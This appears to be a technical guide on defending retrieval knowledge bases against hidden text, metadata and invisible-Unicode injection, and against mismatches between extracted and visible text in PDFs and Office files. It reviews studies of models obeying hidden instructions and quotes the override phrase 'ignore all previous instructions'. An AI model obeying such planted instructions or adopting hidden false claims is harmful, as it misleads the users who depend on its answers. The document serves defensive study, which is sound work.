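| Text on a switched-off layer | Removed |
| Fully transparent text | Let through |
| Text outside the page | Let through |
| White text | Let through |
| Text in a mode that leaves no ink | Let through |
| Text used only as a mask | Let through |
| Text outside the visible region | Let through |
| Text under an opaque shape | Let through |
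| Text squeezed to almost no width | Let through |

The documentation lists transparent and off-page text, but both got through in the test. The documentation and the test may cover different versions or settings, so an operator should run test files through the installed version. The white 3-point text in the Connecticut motion would probably have passed these filters too.

Whether a filter catches hidden text can also depend on how much is hidden. The file-processing route for Kimi K2.6 removed most standalone hidden paragraphs, but it usually let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible code. One extra digit is enough to change a pump's pressure rating. A filter that passes a test with hidden paragraphs therefore also needs a test with hidden fragments inside visible lines.

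### Metadata as a separate channel

The metadata sample that the Split-View scanner missed is a different problem, because metadata was never part of the page and so isn't hidden by formatting.

A PDF can store metadata in its document properties and in XMP, a block of structured text with many of the same fields. Apache PDFBox's *Working with Metadata*, a guide to a PDF programming library, lists title, author, subject, keywords and dates among the document properties. pdfnaut's *Modifying PDF metadata*, from another library's manual, shows a file with XMP and no document properties. According to the same manual, some fields in one format have no equivalent in the other. A tool that clears only the document properties can therefore leave a planted sentence in the XMP.

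PDFs can also contain annotations, such as comments attached to a page. Web pages have HTML comments and descriptive tags, and most formats support image descriptions (alternative text). The brochure's supplier could put "certified for 80 bar" in any of these.

A false keyword in a PDF's metadata can affect search, depending on the loader and the next step in the pipeline. According to its documentation, LangChain's PyPDFLoader puts the title, author, subject, keywords and dates in a metadata field, apart from the page text. The false keyword has no effect on search if the pipeline embeds only the page text, but it becomes part of the passage if a developer adds the title and keywords to each chunk to improve retrieval.

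Other extractors include some of this material in their output. Li found that markitdown, a Microsoft converter, outputs alternative text and shape names from PowerPoint files. Speaker notes and hidden cells raise the same problem. Li describes extractors' behaviour as largely undocumented, and tested ten of them by placing a unique marker in each location that can hold text and searching the output for it. Operators can test their own loaders the same way, then query the finished RAG system about the markers to see which ones it retrieves.

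People already plant instructions in these places. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. About 70% were in places that browsers never display:

- 7,887 in HTTP headers, which a web server sends along with the page
- 1,996 in structured data, mostly intended for search engines
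- 675 in comments
- 221 in page metadata such as titles and descriptive tags

Many of the instructions came from site owners who wanted to keep scrapers away or identify bots, so an instruction in a comment isn't necessarily an attack on a knowledge base. The search also relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would miss a false claim in the same places.

The researchers then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of these prompts and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on HTML. Errors account for part of this difference, because a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mainly on pages too long for the model. But the rate was also 1.1% on structured snapshots of the rendered page, where only 3.5% of runs produced errors. Markup probably helps the model distinguish such text from ordinary content. A loader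 that flattens pages to plain text should therefore remove hidden text first.

False descriptions can do more damage where a system searches images by their captions. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) added one false caption per question to a store of captioned images, without changing the images. The system's answer contained the attacker's claim in up to 91.6% of cases on one set of questions and up to 66.7% on another. The 91.6% came from a retriever that found the right image for only 15% of those questions before the attack. With the other three retrievers, the rates on those questions were between 37% and 53%, still high for a single planted caption.

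### Stripping, labelling or scanning metadata

| Approach | What it prevents | What it loses or misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strip the metadata | Text in these fields reaching the model | Image descriptions, dates and authorship |
| Store it in separate, labelled fields | Metadata mixing with the document's own text | Search matches on those fields, and any false values |
| Scan it and keep it | Obvious instructions | False claims that look like ordinary metadata |

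Of the three options, stripping protects best against planted text, but it also removes the description of a pressure chart, which may be the chart's only text version. An operator should strip only the copy that goes into the knowledge base, since blind colleagues need the descriptions when they open the original. Dates in the metadata matter when a supplier sends a new price list every year and the page doesn't show which year it covers.

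An operator can strip some metadata fields and keep others, but advice written for other purposes may be wrong for a knowledge base. The manual for pikepdf, a tool for editing PDFs, recommends copying the title, author, description and subject into a rebuilt file, and leaving out timestamps and identifiers because they describe the old one. For a knowledge base, the fields it recommends copying are mostly the riskier ones, because the title, description and subject are free text and can hold a sentence about certification. If the software checks the format, a date field can hold a false date but not an instruction or a claim about a pump.

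Storing metadata separately from the page text keeps more information. The embedding model receives only the text, and the software uses the metadata fields to sort or filter results. If the fields also go into the prompt, the operator may want to label them "supplied by the sender, not checked", but the model may not act on that label. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) found that models use some kinds of metadata without prompting, use others only when the prompt tells them to, and ignore the rest even then. Leaving unchecked fields out of the prompt is safer than relying on the model to discount them.

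Scanning loses the least information, but a search for commands would miss "80 bar, certified" in the keywords field. Edemacu and Shokri tested a different check, which measures how closely a caption matches its image, but the scores for false and genuine captions overlapped almost completely. Rewording users' questions lowered the highest attack success rate only from 91.6% to 87.1%. Few other studies from 2025 or 2026 measure defences for metadata, and most of the evidence is about attacks.

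### Invisible and misleading characters

The other sample that the Split-View scanner missed used zero-width characters, which a scanner can look for in the extracted text.

Unicode includes many characters that have no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 of its control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 with no visible effect. Some of those may show up in other programs. Four kinds of character matter most to a defender:

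- **Zero-width characters** take up no space. One inside a word can stop a keyword search from finding the word, and a long run of them can encode a message.
- **Tag characters** duplicate the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation in a range that almost no font draws, as *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) explains. They can spell out a whole sentence that leaves no trace on the screen.
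- **Text-direction controls** change whether software displays text from left to right or from right to left, so the order on the page can differ from the order in the file.
- **Lookalike letters** include the Cyrillic "a", which looks the same as the Latin one in most fonts but is a different letter to software.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models obey instructions that people can't see. It asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions, with an instruction encoded in zero-width or tag characters to give a different answer. With no tools and no hint about the hidden text, the models obeyed at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run Python code, the rate was 0% to 11%. When the system prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations.

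Someone who can only add a document usually can't change the system prompt, so the risk looks small for a RAG assistant that only answers questions. It is larger for an agent that can run code. The models in the test are no longer current, and *On Seeding Watermarks* mentions reports since 2024 of leading models following instructions in tag characters. Removing the characters is easy enough that an operator needn't rely on the model to ignore them.

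### One string through NFKC

Cleaning often starts with NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that replaces variant forms of characters with their ordinary equivalents. Suppose that the brochure contains this line:

８０ bar = 8×10⁶ Pa

The digits in "８０" are the full-width forms used in East Asian typesetting. Suppose also that the "a" in "bar" is Cyrillic, a zero-width space follows the "b", and an invisible tag character follows "Pa".

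| Part of the line | After NFKC |
| --- | --- |
| Wide digits "８０" | Ordinary digits "80" |
| Zero-width space in "bar" | Unchanged |
| Cyrillic "a" in "bar" | Unchanged |
| Superscript in "10⁶" | Ordinary digit, giving "106" |
| Tag character after "Pa" | Unchanged |

The line now looks like "80 bar = 8×106 Pa". A search for "80" will find it, but a search for "bar" won't, because the word still contains a Cyrillic letter and an invisible space. NFKC also leaves text-direction controls unchanged.

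NFKC has also damaged a correct figure by changing 8×10⁶ pascals (80 bar) to 8×106, which equals 848. A knowledge base of technical documents should therefore apply NFKC only to a separate copy used for searching and scanning, and keep the original characters in the passages the model reads.

### Removing characters without damaging text

The suspicious characters that NFKC leaves behind need their own rules, and each rule has exceptions. Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage text in Indic scripts, where joiners control how letters combine, and would break emoji. A family emoji, for example, is several people linked by zero-width joiners. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner inside many ordinary words, such as verbs with the prefix "mi-", to stop two letters from connecting. Graves recommends looking for the patterns that encode messages instead of removing whole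 categories. A long run of zero-width characters in an English brochure fits such a pattern, unlike a single non-joiner between two Persian letters.

Tag characters are easier to handle because they have almost no ordinary use outside a few flag emoji, including those of England, Scotland and Wales. Direction controls are useful in Arabic and Hebrew documents that include product names in Latin script, but they are rarely needed in a document written entirely in English.

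Lookalike letters need more care, because a rule that replaced every Cyrillic "a" with a Latin one would corrupt Russian text. Checking for words that mix two alphabets works better and would catch the altered "bar". It would also flag "ΔP", the usual symbol for a pressure difference, which mixes Greek and Latin letters and could appear throughout a pump manual. An operator can add such symbols to a list of exceptions.

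Whatever the rules, the software should record what it found before deleting anything. Forty tag characters in a price list are a reason to look at the whole file, but reviewers won't know to look if the software removes the characters without recording them.

There are also few published measurements of this kind of cleaning. Graves measured how models respond to invisible text, but not how much of it a filter removes or how many harmless documents the filter damages. An operator with Persian or Hindi documents can get a first estimate of the damage by running the cleaner over them and having someone who reads the language check the changed words.

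## Comparing the extracted text with the rendered page

To confirm what a static scan has flagged, software has to render the page as an image and then read that image with OCR or a vision model (a language model that accepts images).

An operator can put the text read from the page image into the knowledge base and ignore the text layer, which is the text stored in the file. Or they can keep the text layer and use the image only to check it.

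### Replacing the text layer or checking it

| | Replace the text layer | Check the text layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White line claiming 80 bar | Stays out of the knowledge base | Gets in unless the check flags it |
| "50" on the page, "80" in the font table | Stored as "50" | Flagged if the check compares numbers |
| Scan with an invisible OCR layer | New OCR text replaces the old | Passes where the old text matches the image |
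| Evidence of tampering | Lost unless someone keeps the original file | A list of words missing from the page |
| Effect of an OCR mistake | A wrong word in the knowledge base | A false alarm |

In a searchable scan, invisible OCR text lies over an image of the page. A static check might flag the file because of the hidden text, but a comparison with the image passes it because the same words appear there. Replacing the text layer with new OCR output is also harmless here, but it discards any corrections someone made to the old text.

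OCRmyPDF, an open-source program that adds OCR text to PDFs, can do the replacing, but only in one of its modes. OCRmyPDF's *Advanced features*, a page of its manual, describes three ways to treat pages that already contain text:

- **Force** turns every page into an image, discards the hidden text and runs OCR on the result.
- **Redo** strips out invisible text, keeps the visible text as it is, and runs OCR only on the rest of the page.
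- **Skip** leaves pages with text alone.

A false font table would survive redo mode, because the text it maps to the wrong characters is visible. According to the manual, redo also can't recognise text that another program drew and then painted over, so a line hidden that way would probably survive too. Force mode deals with both, but it also flattens form fields and discards the structural tags that help screen readers, so an operator should run it on a copy.

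Some services give the model both the extracted text and images of the pages. According to OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs*, the company's API does this with PDFs. Google's *Document understanding* describes "native vision" for PDFs, but Gemini 3 also receives the text embedded in the file. So hidden text can still reach the model even when a vendor truthfully advertises vision. A model that has both versions could in principle detect a mismatch, but in Liu and Ming's tests of these two APIs, the models often answered from the false version.

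### Accuracy and cost of reading page images

The usual objection to rendering everything is the price. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small OCR models, lists March 2026 prices of $1.50 per 1,000 pages for OCR from Amazon or Google, and $30 per 1,000 pages for a Google extraction service that uses generative AI. At those rates, the operator would pay $60 or $1,200 to read 10,000 four-page brochures, and would pay it only once, at ingestion.

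*The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst, 2026) measured how much energy three local tools used to convert PDFs to text.

| Tool | How it reads the file | Digital contracts (mWh per page) | Scanned forms (mWh per page) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docling | Embedded text, or OCR if there is none | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 4.3 | 4.7 |
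| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | Vision model | 75.1 | 83.5 |

On the contracts, the choice of tool changed the accuracy of general-purpose models by at most 6 percentage points, and no tool was consistently the most accurate. So reading these contracts from images with Tesseract caused no clear loss of accuracy, though it took about three times the energy of reading the embedded text. Li's estimate of a hundredfold gap applies to vision models. On the scanned forms, where layout matters more, using the vision model raised the accuracy of nearly all the general-purpose models by 7 to 15 points.

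An operator can also keep the page images and show them to a vision model whenever someone asks a question. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models from Google and OpenAI. When the models received only the pages with the evidence, which is close to what a good RAG system retrieves, images raised average accuracy from 61% to 71% on a company's support articles and from 56% to 66% on a public set of longer documents. Average cost rose from $0.61 to $0.91 per 100 questions, and the time per question rose from 3.3 to 4.9 seconds.

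Adding text to the images made little difference on average, although OpenAI's two models gained about 5 points on the support articles. This suggests that defenders can drop the text layer with little loss of accuracy. The text in these tests came from OCR, not the files' own text layers, so the experiment can't show how hidden text would have affected the answers.

OCR and vision models still make mistakes on clean pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 parsers and vision models on 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a version photographed or shared as a screenshot. The best parser, TeleOCR, scored 87 out of 100 on the clean images, which are the kind an operator gets by rendering PDFs. The score combines text, tables and formulas, so it doesn't measure word accuracy alone. Scores fell by an average of 12 points on the photographs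 and screenshots, which matters for paper documents that arrive as phone pictures.

TeleOCR scored almost 97 on OmniDocBench, an older benchmark, according to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). A ten-point drop between two sets of documents is a good reason for operators to test a parser on their own files. The kind of error also matters. On one clean page in the newer benchmark, a parser left out the label "Social" and its weight of 25% but kept the labels on either side, and a reader could not tell from the output that a line was missing.

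Vision models also tend to correct what they read. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on clearly printed text in which some words had scrambled letters. Traditional OCR programs never restored the original word. olmOCR-2, a vision model built for OCR, restored it 59% of the time, and Qwen3.5-4B did so 27% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash never did, so the problem is avoidable. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic, and all five vision models departed further from the printed text than the traditional systems did.

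A vision model may "fix" text that looks like a typo, such as a model code in a pump catalogue, leaving the knowledge base with a code that appears nowhere on the page. When the model is used to compare the extracted text with the rendered page, the same tendency can create a false difference or hide a real one. Traditional OCR is safer for this check, though even Tesseract uses a dictionary by default. OCRmyPDF's manual shows how to turn the dictionary off, since it may interfere with documents such as lists of part numbers.

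### The Gemini page-length test

Rendering protects a knowledge base only if the software renders every page. Liu and Ming found no gaps when they tested Gemini 3's web chat on one-page files. They then padded each file with harmless pages and left the altered page at the end.

The chat still exposed no gaps at 40 or 80 pages, but at 120 pages it exposed 21 of the 25: all three semantic overrides, all 11 kinds of hidden text, six of the eight font-decoding gaps and one of the three reading-order gaps. That is worse than the 12 gaps Gemini's API exposed on short files.

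Liu and Ming couldn't see inside the service, but the obvious explanation is that it switched from page images to extracted text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, probably to save money. The user got no notice of the change. Someone who had tested the chat only with short files would have concluded that it was immune.

Other products have similar limits. Anthropic's help page *Upload files to Claude* says that Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Anthropic documents this switch, but a person who uploads a long report may never have read the page. Short files uploaded in web chat aren't safe either, as Sonnet 4.6's results showed.

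Some pipelines choose between OCR and the text layer page by page. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) describes a system that sends a page to OCR only if images cover more than 80% of it. In a collection of 10,507 pages, 853 (8.1%) went to OCR, and the software read the rest from the text layer. This is a sensible way to save money on files without hidden text. But the system would read a mostly text brochure page from the text layer, including its white line about certification, and the operator might still describe the whole system as "using OCR".

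In all these designs, the person who made the file decides how long it is and how much of each page is pictures, so an attacker can choose how the software processes it. An operator who relies on rendering should therefore forbid falling back to the text layer and quarantine any file with a page that the software can't render or read.

The software should also record which method it used for each page, because failures are easy to overlook in a large batch. OCRmyPDF, for example, gives Tesseract three minutes per page by default and inserts the page without OCR if Tesseract runs out of time. An operator who tests loaders with hidden markers should also put one on the last page of a very long file.

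### PhantomLint's consistency test

An operator who keeps the text layer has a different problem, which is deciding which of the many small differences between text and image deserve attention. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, presents a program that looks only at passages resembling instructions to an AI system. It handles PDFs and web pages, and works as follows:

1. Divide the document's text into blocks, such as paragraphs.
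2. Search each block for suspicious passages. By default, the program measures how close each stretch of text is in meaning to ten phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions".
3. If a block contains a suspicious passage, find the smallest rectangle on the page that holds the block.
4. Render that rectangle and run OCR on it.
5. List the words that are in the block's text but not in the OCR text. Murray calls this list the difference, Δ.
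6. Flag any text that is both suspicious and in Δ.

If S is the suspicious text, the program flags S ∩ Δ, the text that appears in both S and Δ. If there is none, the block passes.

Suppose that the pump supplier's brochure advertises a support chatbot, and that the page has two lines of text:

- In black: *Our chatbot rejects messages such as "Ignore all previous instructions".*
- In white: *Ignore all previous instructions.*

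| Step | Black line | White line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious text | "Ignore all previous instructions" | "Ignore all previous instructions" |
| OCR of the line's own rectangle | The whole line | Nothing |
| Words missing from the image | None | All four |
| Result | Pass | Flag |

A detector that reads only the extracted text can't tell these lines apart, so it would flag both or miss both. Flagging both would cause constant false alarms in a knowledge base that includes security articles and training material, which are full of visible examples like the black line. PhantomLint's test also doesn't depend on how the white line was hidden, so it works for tiny text, text under a picture and text outside the page.

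The example also shows why the rectangle has to be small. If the program ran OCR on the whole page, the OCR text would include the black line, which contains the words "ignore", "all", "previous" and "instructions". The program checks only whether each word occurs somewhere in the OCR text, so it would find all four, Δ would be empty, and the white line would pass. The same would happen if the PDF library grouped both lines into one block, because the rectangle would then cover both. The protection therefore depends partly on how the library divides the page.

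### PhantomLint's results

Murray first made 26 test files (16 PDFs and 10 web pages) that hid simple prompts using nine types of method. PhantomLint found the prompt in every file.

To measure false alarms, Murray ran the program on 3,257 papers accepted at the 2025 edition of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It wrongly flagged three, a false-positive rate of 0.092%. In two cases OCR had misread letters from outside the English alphabet, and in the third it had struggled with deliberately small print. The rate is low because an OCR mistake causes an alarm only if it falls in or next to suspicious wording. A check of all the text would also flag OCR mistakes elsewhere.

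Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in some accepted papers. PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them. Murray doesn't report a separate search that would show which happened.

The last test used 119 real documents, mostly CVs and research papers. PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 113 documents that had one, and did not flag the six whose prompts were visible. A detection counted as a success if the flagged text overlapped with the hidden prompt, even if PhantomLint missed part of it.

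This perfect result is less impressive than it looks because of how Murray collected the documents. Seventeen came from a published list, and most of the others came from Google searches for phrases known from earlier cases. Those phrases are close to the ones on the detector's list. Murray searched for "give this paper a positive review" and "well qualified candidate", and the list has "give a positive review" and "this candidate is well qualified". "Ignore all previous instructions" is in both. The searches were also limited to text that Google had managed to extract.

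The test shows that PhantomLint can confirm that a familiar phrase is hidden, in real files as well as purpose-made ones. It provides little evidence of how the program handles unfamiliar wording, and almost none of how it handles data injection. An injected sentence such as "This pump is certified for 80 bar" doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so step 2 would skip it and the program would never run OCR on that part of the page.

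An operator could add phrases about certification to the list, but legitimate brochures are full of such phrases, so the program would run OCR on far more blocks and produce more false alarms.

PhantomLint is also slow. It took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, so 10,000 similar papers would take about 190 hours. If a static scan first narrowed these to 1,000, as Liu and Ming's finding rates suggest it could, PhantomLint would take about 19 hours.

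### Differences that a comparison misses

A check has to compare all the text to catch hidden claims as well as hidden instructions, so every OCR mistake counts as a difference. An operator can reduce these false alarms by ignoring a single wrong letter in a long word, but numbers need an exact match because "50" and "80" also differ by only one character. PhantomLint ignores numbers when it identifies hidden text, so it would miss a changed pressure rating even in a sentence it had marked as suspicious.

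Low contrast causes the reverse problem, because OCR can read text that a person can't see. Murray found that Tesseract could read near-white text on a white background. OCR then finds every word, Δ is empty, and the hidden line passes. In a system that replaces the text layer, the line then enters the knowledge base. PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, which helps, but no amount of blur is perfect. Too little leaves hidden text readable to OCR, and too much erases pale footnotes that a careful person could read. A static check of the text's colour against its background is a useful second test because it doesn't depend on OCR quality.

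Comparing the two versions won't catch an instruction printed in ordinary black type, because it appears in both, so a detector has to check the content itself. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that a detector that inspects only embedded text may miss an attack in the page's pixels. OCR can extract such an attack, such as a sentence inside a photograph, that an ordinary extractor would ignore. An operator who switches to OCR should therefore run the content checks on the OCR output.

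Reordered text is harder to catch, because comparing only the words finds nothing when an extractor attaches each pressure rating to the wrong pump. The check also has to compare their order, but OCR is unreliable on order too. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, the best of the 58 systems averaged only 75 out of 100 for reading order across the three versions of each page. A strict comparison of order would flag many harmless two-column pages. Limiting it to tables and lines with numbers would reduce false alarms and still cover the errors most likely to hurt a buyer.

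PhantomLint also looks only for words that are in the extracted text but not on the page, so it tests soundness but not completeness. To catch a dropped footer, a check has to start from OCR of the whole page and look for words missing from the extracted text.

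## Rebuilding the visible text of Office files

Software can often work out what a person sees in a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file without making an image of the page. The published standard for these files, Office Open XML (OOXML), runs to more than 5,000 pages and sets out which text is hidden, how a number appears and whether a footer belongs to the page. An extractor that followed these rules would return most of the visible text correctly, but common extractors ignore many of them.

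Li's November 2026 study of Office files includes two examples of extraction errors. One is a budget spreadsheet that shows a total of $1,000 but stores 1,000,000. The other is a pump manual whose footer gives the maximum safe pressure as 80 psi (about 5.5 bar). Widely used extractors return 1,000,000 for the spreadsheet and leave out the manual's footer. Neither error involves hidden text, so even a filter that removed all of it would not fix them.

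### Errors that remain after hidden text is removed

An Excel cell holds a value, and a number format controls how Excel displays it. According to Microsoft's guide to custom formats, a comma after the digits in a format divides the displayed number by 1,000, so two commas and an "M" turn 12,200,000 into "12.2M". Many people use such formats to show figures in thousands or millions. The file can store the format separately from the value, so an extractor that reads only the cell returns 12,200,000 instead of "12.2M".

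A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 but display 1,000. In an honest budget headed "thousands of dollars", a reader combines the heading with the displayed 1,000 and correctly gets a million. An extractor that returns the same heading with the stored 1,000,000 makes the total look like a billion to the model. If there is no heading, the stored million may be correct, in which case the displayed 1,000 misleads the person reading the sheet. Restoring the displayed number gives the model the same figure as the person who approved the file, but it doesn't establish which figure is right.

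Word stores headers, footers and footnotes apart from the main text, and some extractors read only the main text. In Liu and Ming's terms, their extraction is sound but incomplete. The engineer can't tell from the model's summary of the pump manual that a pressure limit is missing.

AI products also have trouble with these parts of a file when there is no attack. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested chat products on ordinary Office files in April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 17% on questions about Word headers, compared with 69% on Word questions overall. The benchmark tests whole products, so it can't show how much of the low header score was due to extraction.

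PowerPoint has a different problem, because a slide stores text boxes with their positions but no reading order. In Li's example, a slide reads "Contractor indemnifies Client" and the extracted text reads "Client indemnifies Contractor". The extracted text contains all three visible words but reverses who indemnifies whom.

Microsoft Office's cleaning tool, the Document Inspector, would remove some visible text from incoming files and leave some hidden text in place. It is meant for people who want to avoid leaking information in files they send. According to Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks*, it removes headers and footers, so it would delete the 80 psi limit. It can't detect white text on a white background, and deleting hidden rows can change the results of formulas in a spreadsheet.

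### Ten extractors and 31 channels

Li calls each place in a file that can hold text a channel, and tested which channels ten popular extractors read. An ordinary search for channels in the source code of python-pptx, a PowerPoint library, found only two types of XML element, because the library declares indirectly what it reads. An analysis that accounted for this found 179. Li used the results to choose where to place markers in the test files.

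In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. Extractors exposed hidden text in 19 of these channels and dropped visible text in the other 12.

| Format | Unseen text exposed | Visible text dropped | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PowerPoint | 10 channels | 1 channel | Exposed speaker notes and off-slide text |
| Word | 4 channels | 8 channels | Dropped footers, footnotes and text boxes |
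| Excel | 5 channels | 3 channels | Exposed hidden sheets, dropped chart text |

Extractors that drop less visible text often expose more hidden text. On Word files, python-docx exposed one hidden channel and dropped six visible ones, while Apache Tika exposed three and dropped one. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026), a separate study of Office files, found a similar pattern across 13 tools and 21 ways that extracted text can differ from the Office view. The two tools with the broadest coverage, markitdown and Tika, exposed 17 and 16 of the 21. An operator who switches to a more thorough extractor to recover the 80 psi footer may therefore also let in more hidden text.

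An upgrade can have the same effect. In that study, version 3.8.3 of the converter pandoc left out a text box placed off the page, but version 3.10 included it. Operators should therefore rerun their marker tests whenever they update a loader.

Li also tested how extractors present visible text. Six of seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000 for the cell that displays $1,000, and only Tika returned the displayed figure. Of the five PowerPoint extractors, only Docling put the text boxes on a test slide in the right order.

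Tika handles that format correctly but gets others wrong. It formats numbers with the Apache POI library, and POI's documentation page, *public class DataFormatter*, gives an example of a pattern that comes out wrong. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Tika and the other seven spreadsheet tools all returned the stored value when a format replaced the number with fixed text or displayed nothing. They also returned an outdated formula result that Excel would recalculate on opening the file. Changing the loader can make a large difference for Word files, but it is unlikely to solve the problem for spreadsheets.

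### Five scenarios on eight products

Li turned these differences into five test scenarios, none of which contains an instruction to the model. In October 2026, Li ran each scenario ten times on eight products. Four were chat assistants (Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four were coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Google Antigravity). A trial counted as a success for the attacker only if the product adopted the wrong reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

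| Scenario | What a person sees | What the attacker wants reported | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden claim | No certification | SOC 2 certification | 65% |
| Dropped footer | Limit of 80 psi | No limit | 58% |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Reading order | Contractor indemnifies Client | Client indemnifies Contractor | 50% |
| Hidden prefix | Authorized | Unauthorized | 61% |

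In the hidden-prefix scenario, the extractor joins an invisible "un" to the visible word "authorized". Because "unauthorized" is an ordinary word, a filter that checks only the extracted text cannot detect the change.

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. Gemini was wrong in every trial. ChatGPT completely resisted three of the scenarios but misread the number format and reading order scenarios every time, the two with no hidden or missing text. The number format scenario was also the most successful across all the products.

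Claude Code and Antigravity did best, with failure rates of 24% and 22%, because they often unpacked the file and inspected its parts. In one response, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Yet it missed the footer in all ten trials, and Claude Code got the number format wrong in all ten. A typical RAG loader is less likely to detect such mismatches, because it runs a fixed extraction once and the model never receives the original file.

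These results come from a small number of documents, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how often other Office files would mislead the same products. They also can't show whether the extractor or the model caused an error. Li separated the two in the experiment where three models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4) reported a false SOC 2 certification, by keeping the model and prompt the same and changing only the extracted text. Each model received markitdown's text from either the altered file or a clean version with the same visible content. Li excluded the reading-order scenario because extractors disagree about order, and ran the other four with ten trials per model.

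The models gave the wrong reading in all 120 trials with text from the altered files and the right one in all 120 with text from the clean files. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the budget total against the individual items and found that they added up, because the extractor had also returned the items without their number formats.

The footer scenario is less alarming than the others in this experiment because the models replied "not stated" when asked for the maximum pressure, as the prompt told them to if the text didn't give one. An engineer who gets that reply knows to look elsewhere, but an engineer who asks for a summary of the manual gets no such warning.

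Li ran the same five scenarios on Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text and were wrong every time. Grok-4.6 also used a vision model to look at the rendered document, and it was right every time.

### Why flagging these features doesn't work well

A simple defence would be to flag any file that contains speaker notes, hidden text or an unusual number format. Li counted these features in 2,229 real files from a research collection and national open-data portals.

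| Format | Feature | Share of files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PowerPoint | Speaker notes | 71% |
| PowerPoint | Text outside the slide | 5% |
| Word | Footer | 56% |
| Word | Header | 24% |
| Word | Hidden text | 7% |
| Excel | Number format that materially changes the value | 7% |
| Excel | Hidden sheet | 6% |

A rule against speaker notes would flag seven out of ten presentations, and a rule against footers would flag more than half of all Word documents. Attackers use the same features as everyone else, so these rules wouldn't distinguish harmful files from normal ones. The useful test is whether the extracted text differs from what a person sees when they open the file.

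*Beyond the Editing Canvas* gives more support for flagging some features. In its samples of 2,000 spreadsheets and 2,000 Word documents, hidden sheets and hidden Word text each appeared in fewer than 2% of files. Number formats that override a value were also that rare, but the study looked for formats that replace or blank out a number, while most of those Li counted were scaling formats. Sixteen of the 21 features were rare enough to help choose which files to inspect. The other five, including hidden columns and image descriptions, each appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% of the relevant files.

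The two studies used different collections, and a company's own files may resemble neither. A finance department's spreadsheets probably contain far more scaled numbers than average. An operator can count how often each feature appears in documents already in the knowledge base, then flag only the rare features.

### How Prism rebuilds the human view

Li's defence, a program called Prism, follows the display rules in the OOXML standard and gives the model only the text that a person would see. The main part, the static interpreter, works from the file alone. For a file f, Li writes the result as C(f):

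C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

The steps run from the inside of the formula outwards:

1. **Collect the text units.** The program gathers stretches of text, cells and positioned objects from all the relevant parts of the file, including the manual's footer.
2. **Keep the visible ones.** It removes hidden text, rows and sheets. It removes white text only if the page background is also white. It keeps a footer only if the main document refers to it, because a file can contain a footer that no page uses.
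3. **Apply the display formats.** It works out what each cell shows, so 1,000,000 becomes 1,000 in the budget.
4. **Put the units in order.** It follows the order that the standard defines for paragraphs and cells. For floating text boxes in Word, it treats boxes at nearly the same height as one line and reads them from left to right.
5. **Join them into text.** Because the hidden "un" has already gone, the word comes out as "authorized".

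The order matters in the last example because a program that joined the text before looking for hidden words would have to take "unauthorized" apart again.

The visible text of an Office file can depend on the software that draws the page. Suppose a Word paragraph contains "the contract is valid" and a floating text box contains the word "not". Two programs may place the box differently, so a person might read "the contract is not valid" in only one of them.

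Prism sends such cases to what Li calls a render oracle, which draws the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and has a vision model read each image. Prism uses the order from the two readings if they agree and marks the passage as ambiguous if they don't. As with extractors, the readings can agree and still be wrong, and neither program is Microsoft Office, which most recipients would use to open the file.

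The oracle decides only questions of layout, while the static interpreter still determines numbers and visibility. For example, one of the two rendering programs misreads the budget's number format, so an operator who relied on that program's page image would have put a wrong total in the knowledge base.

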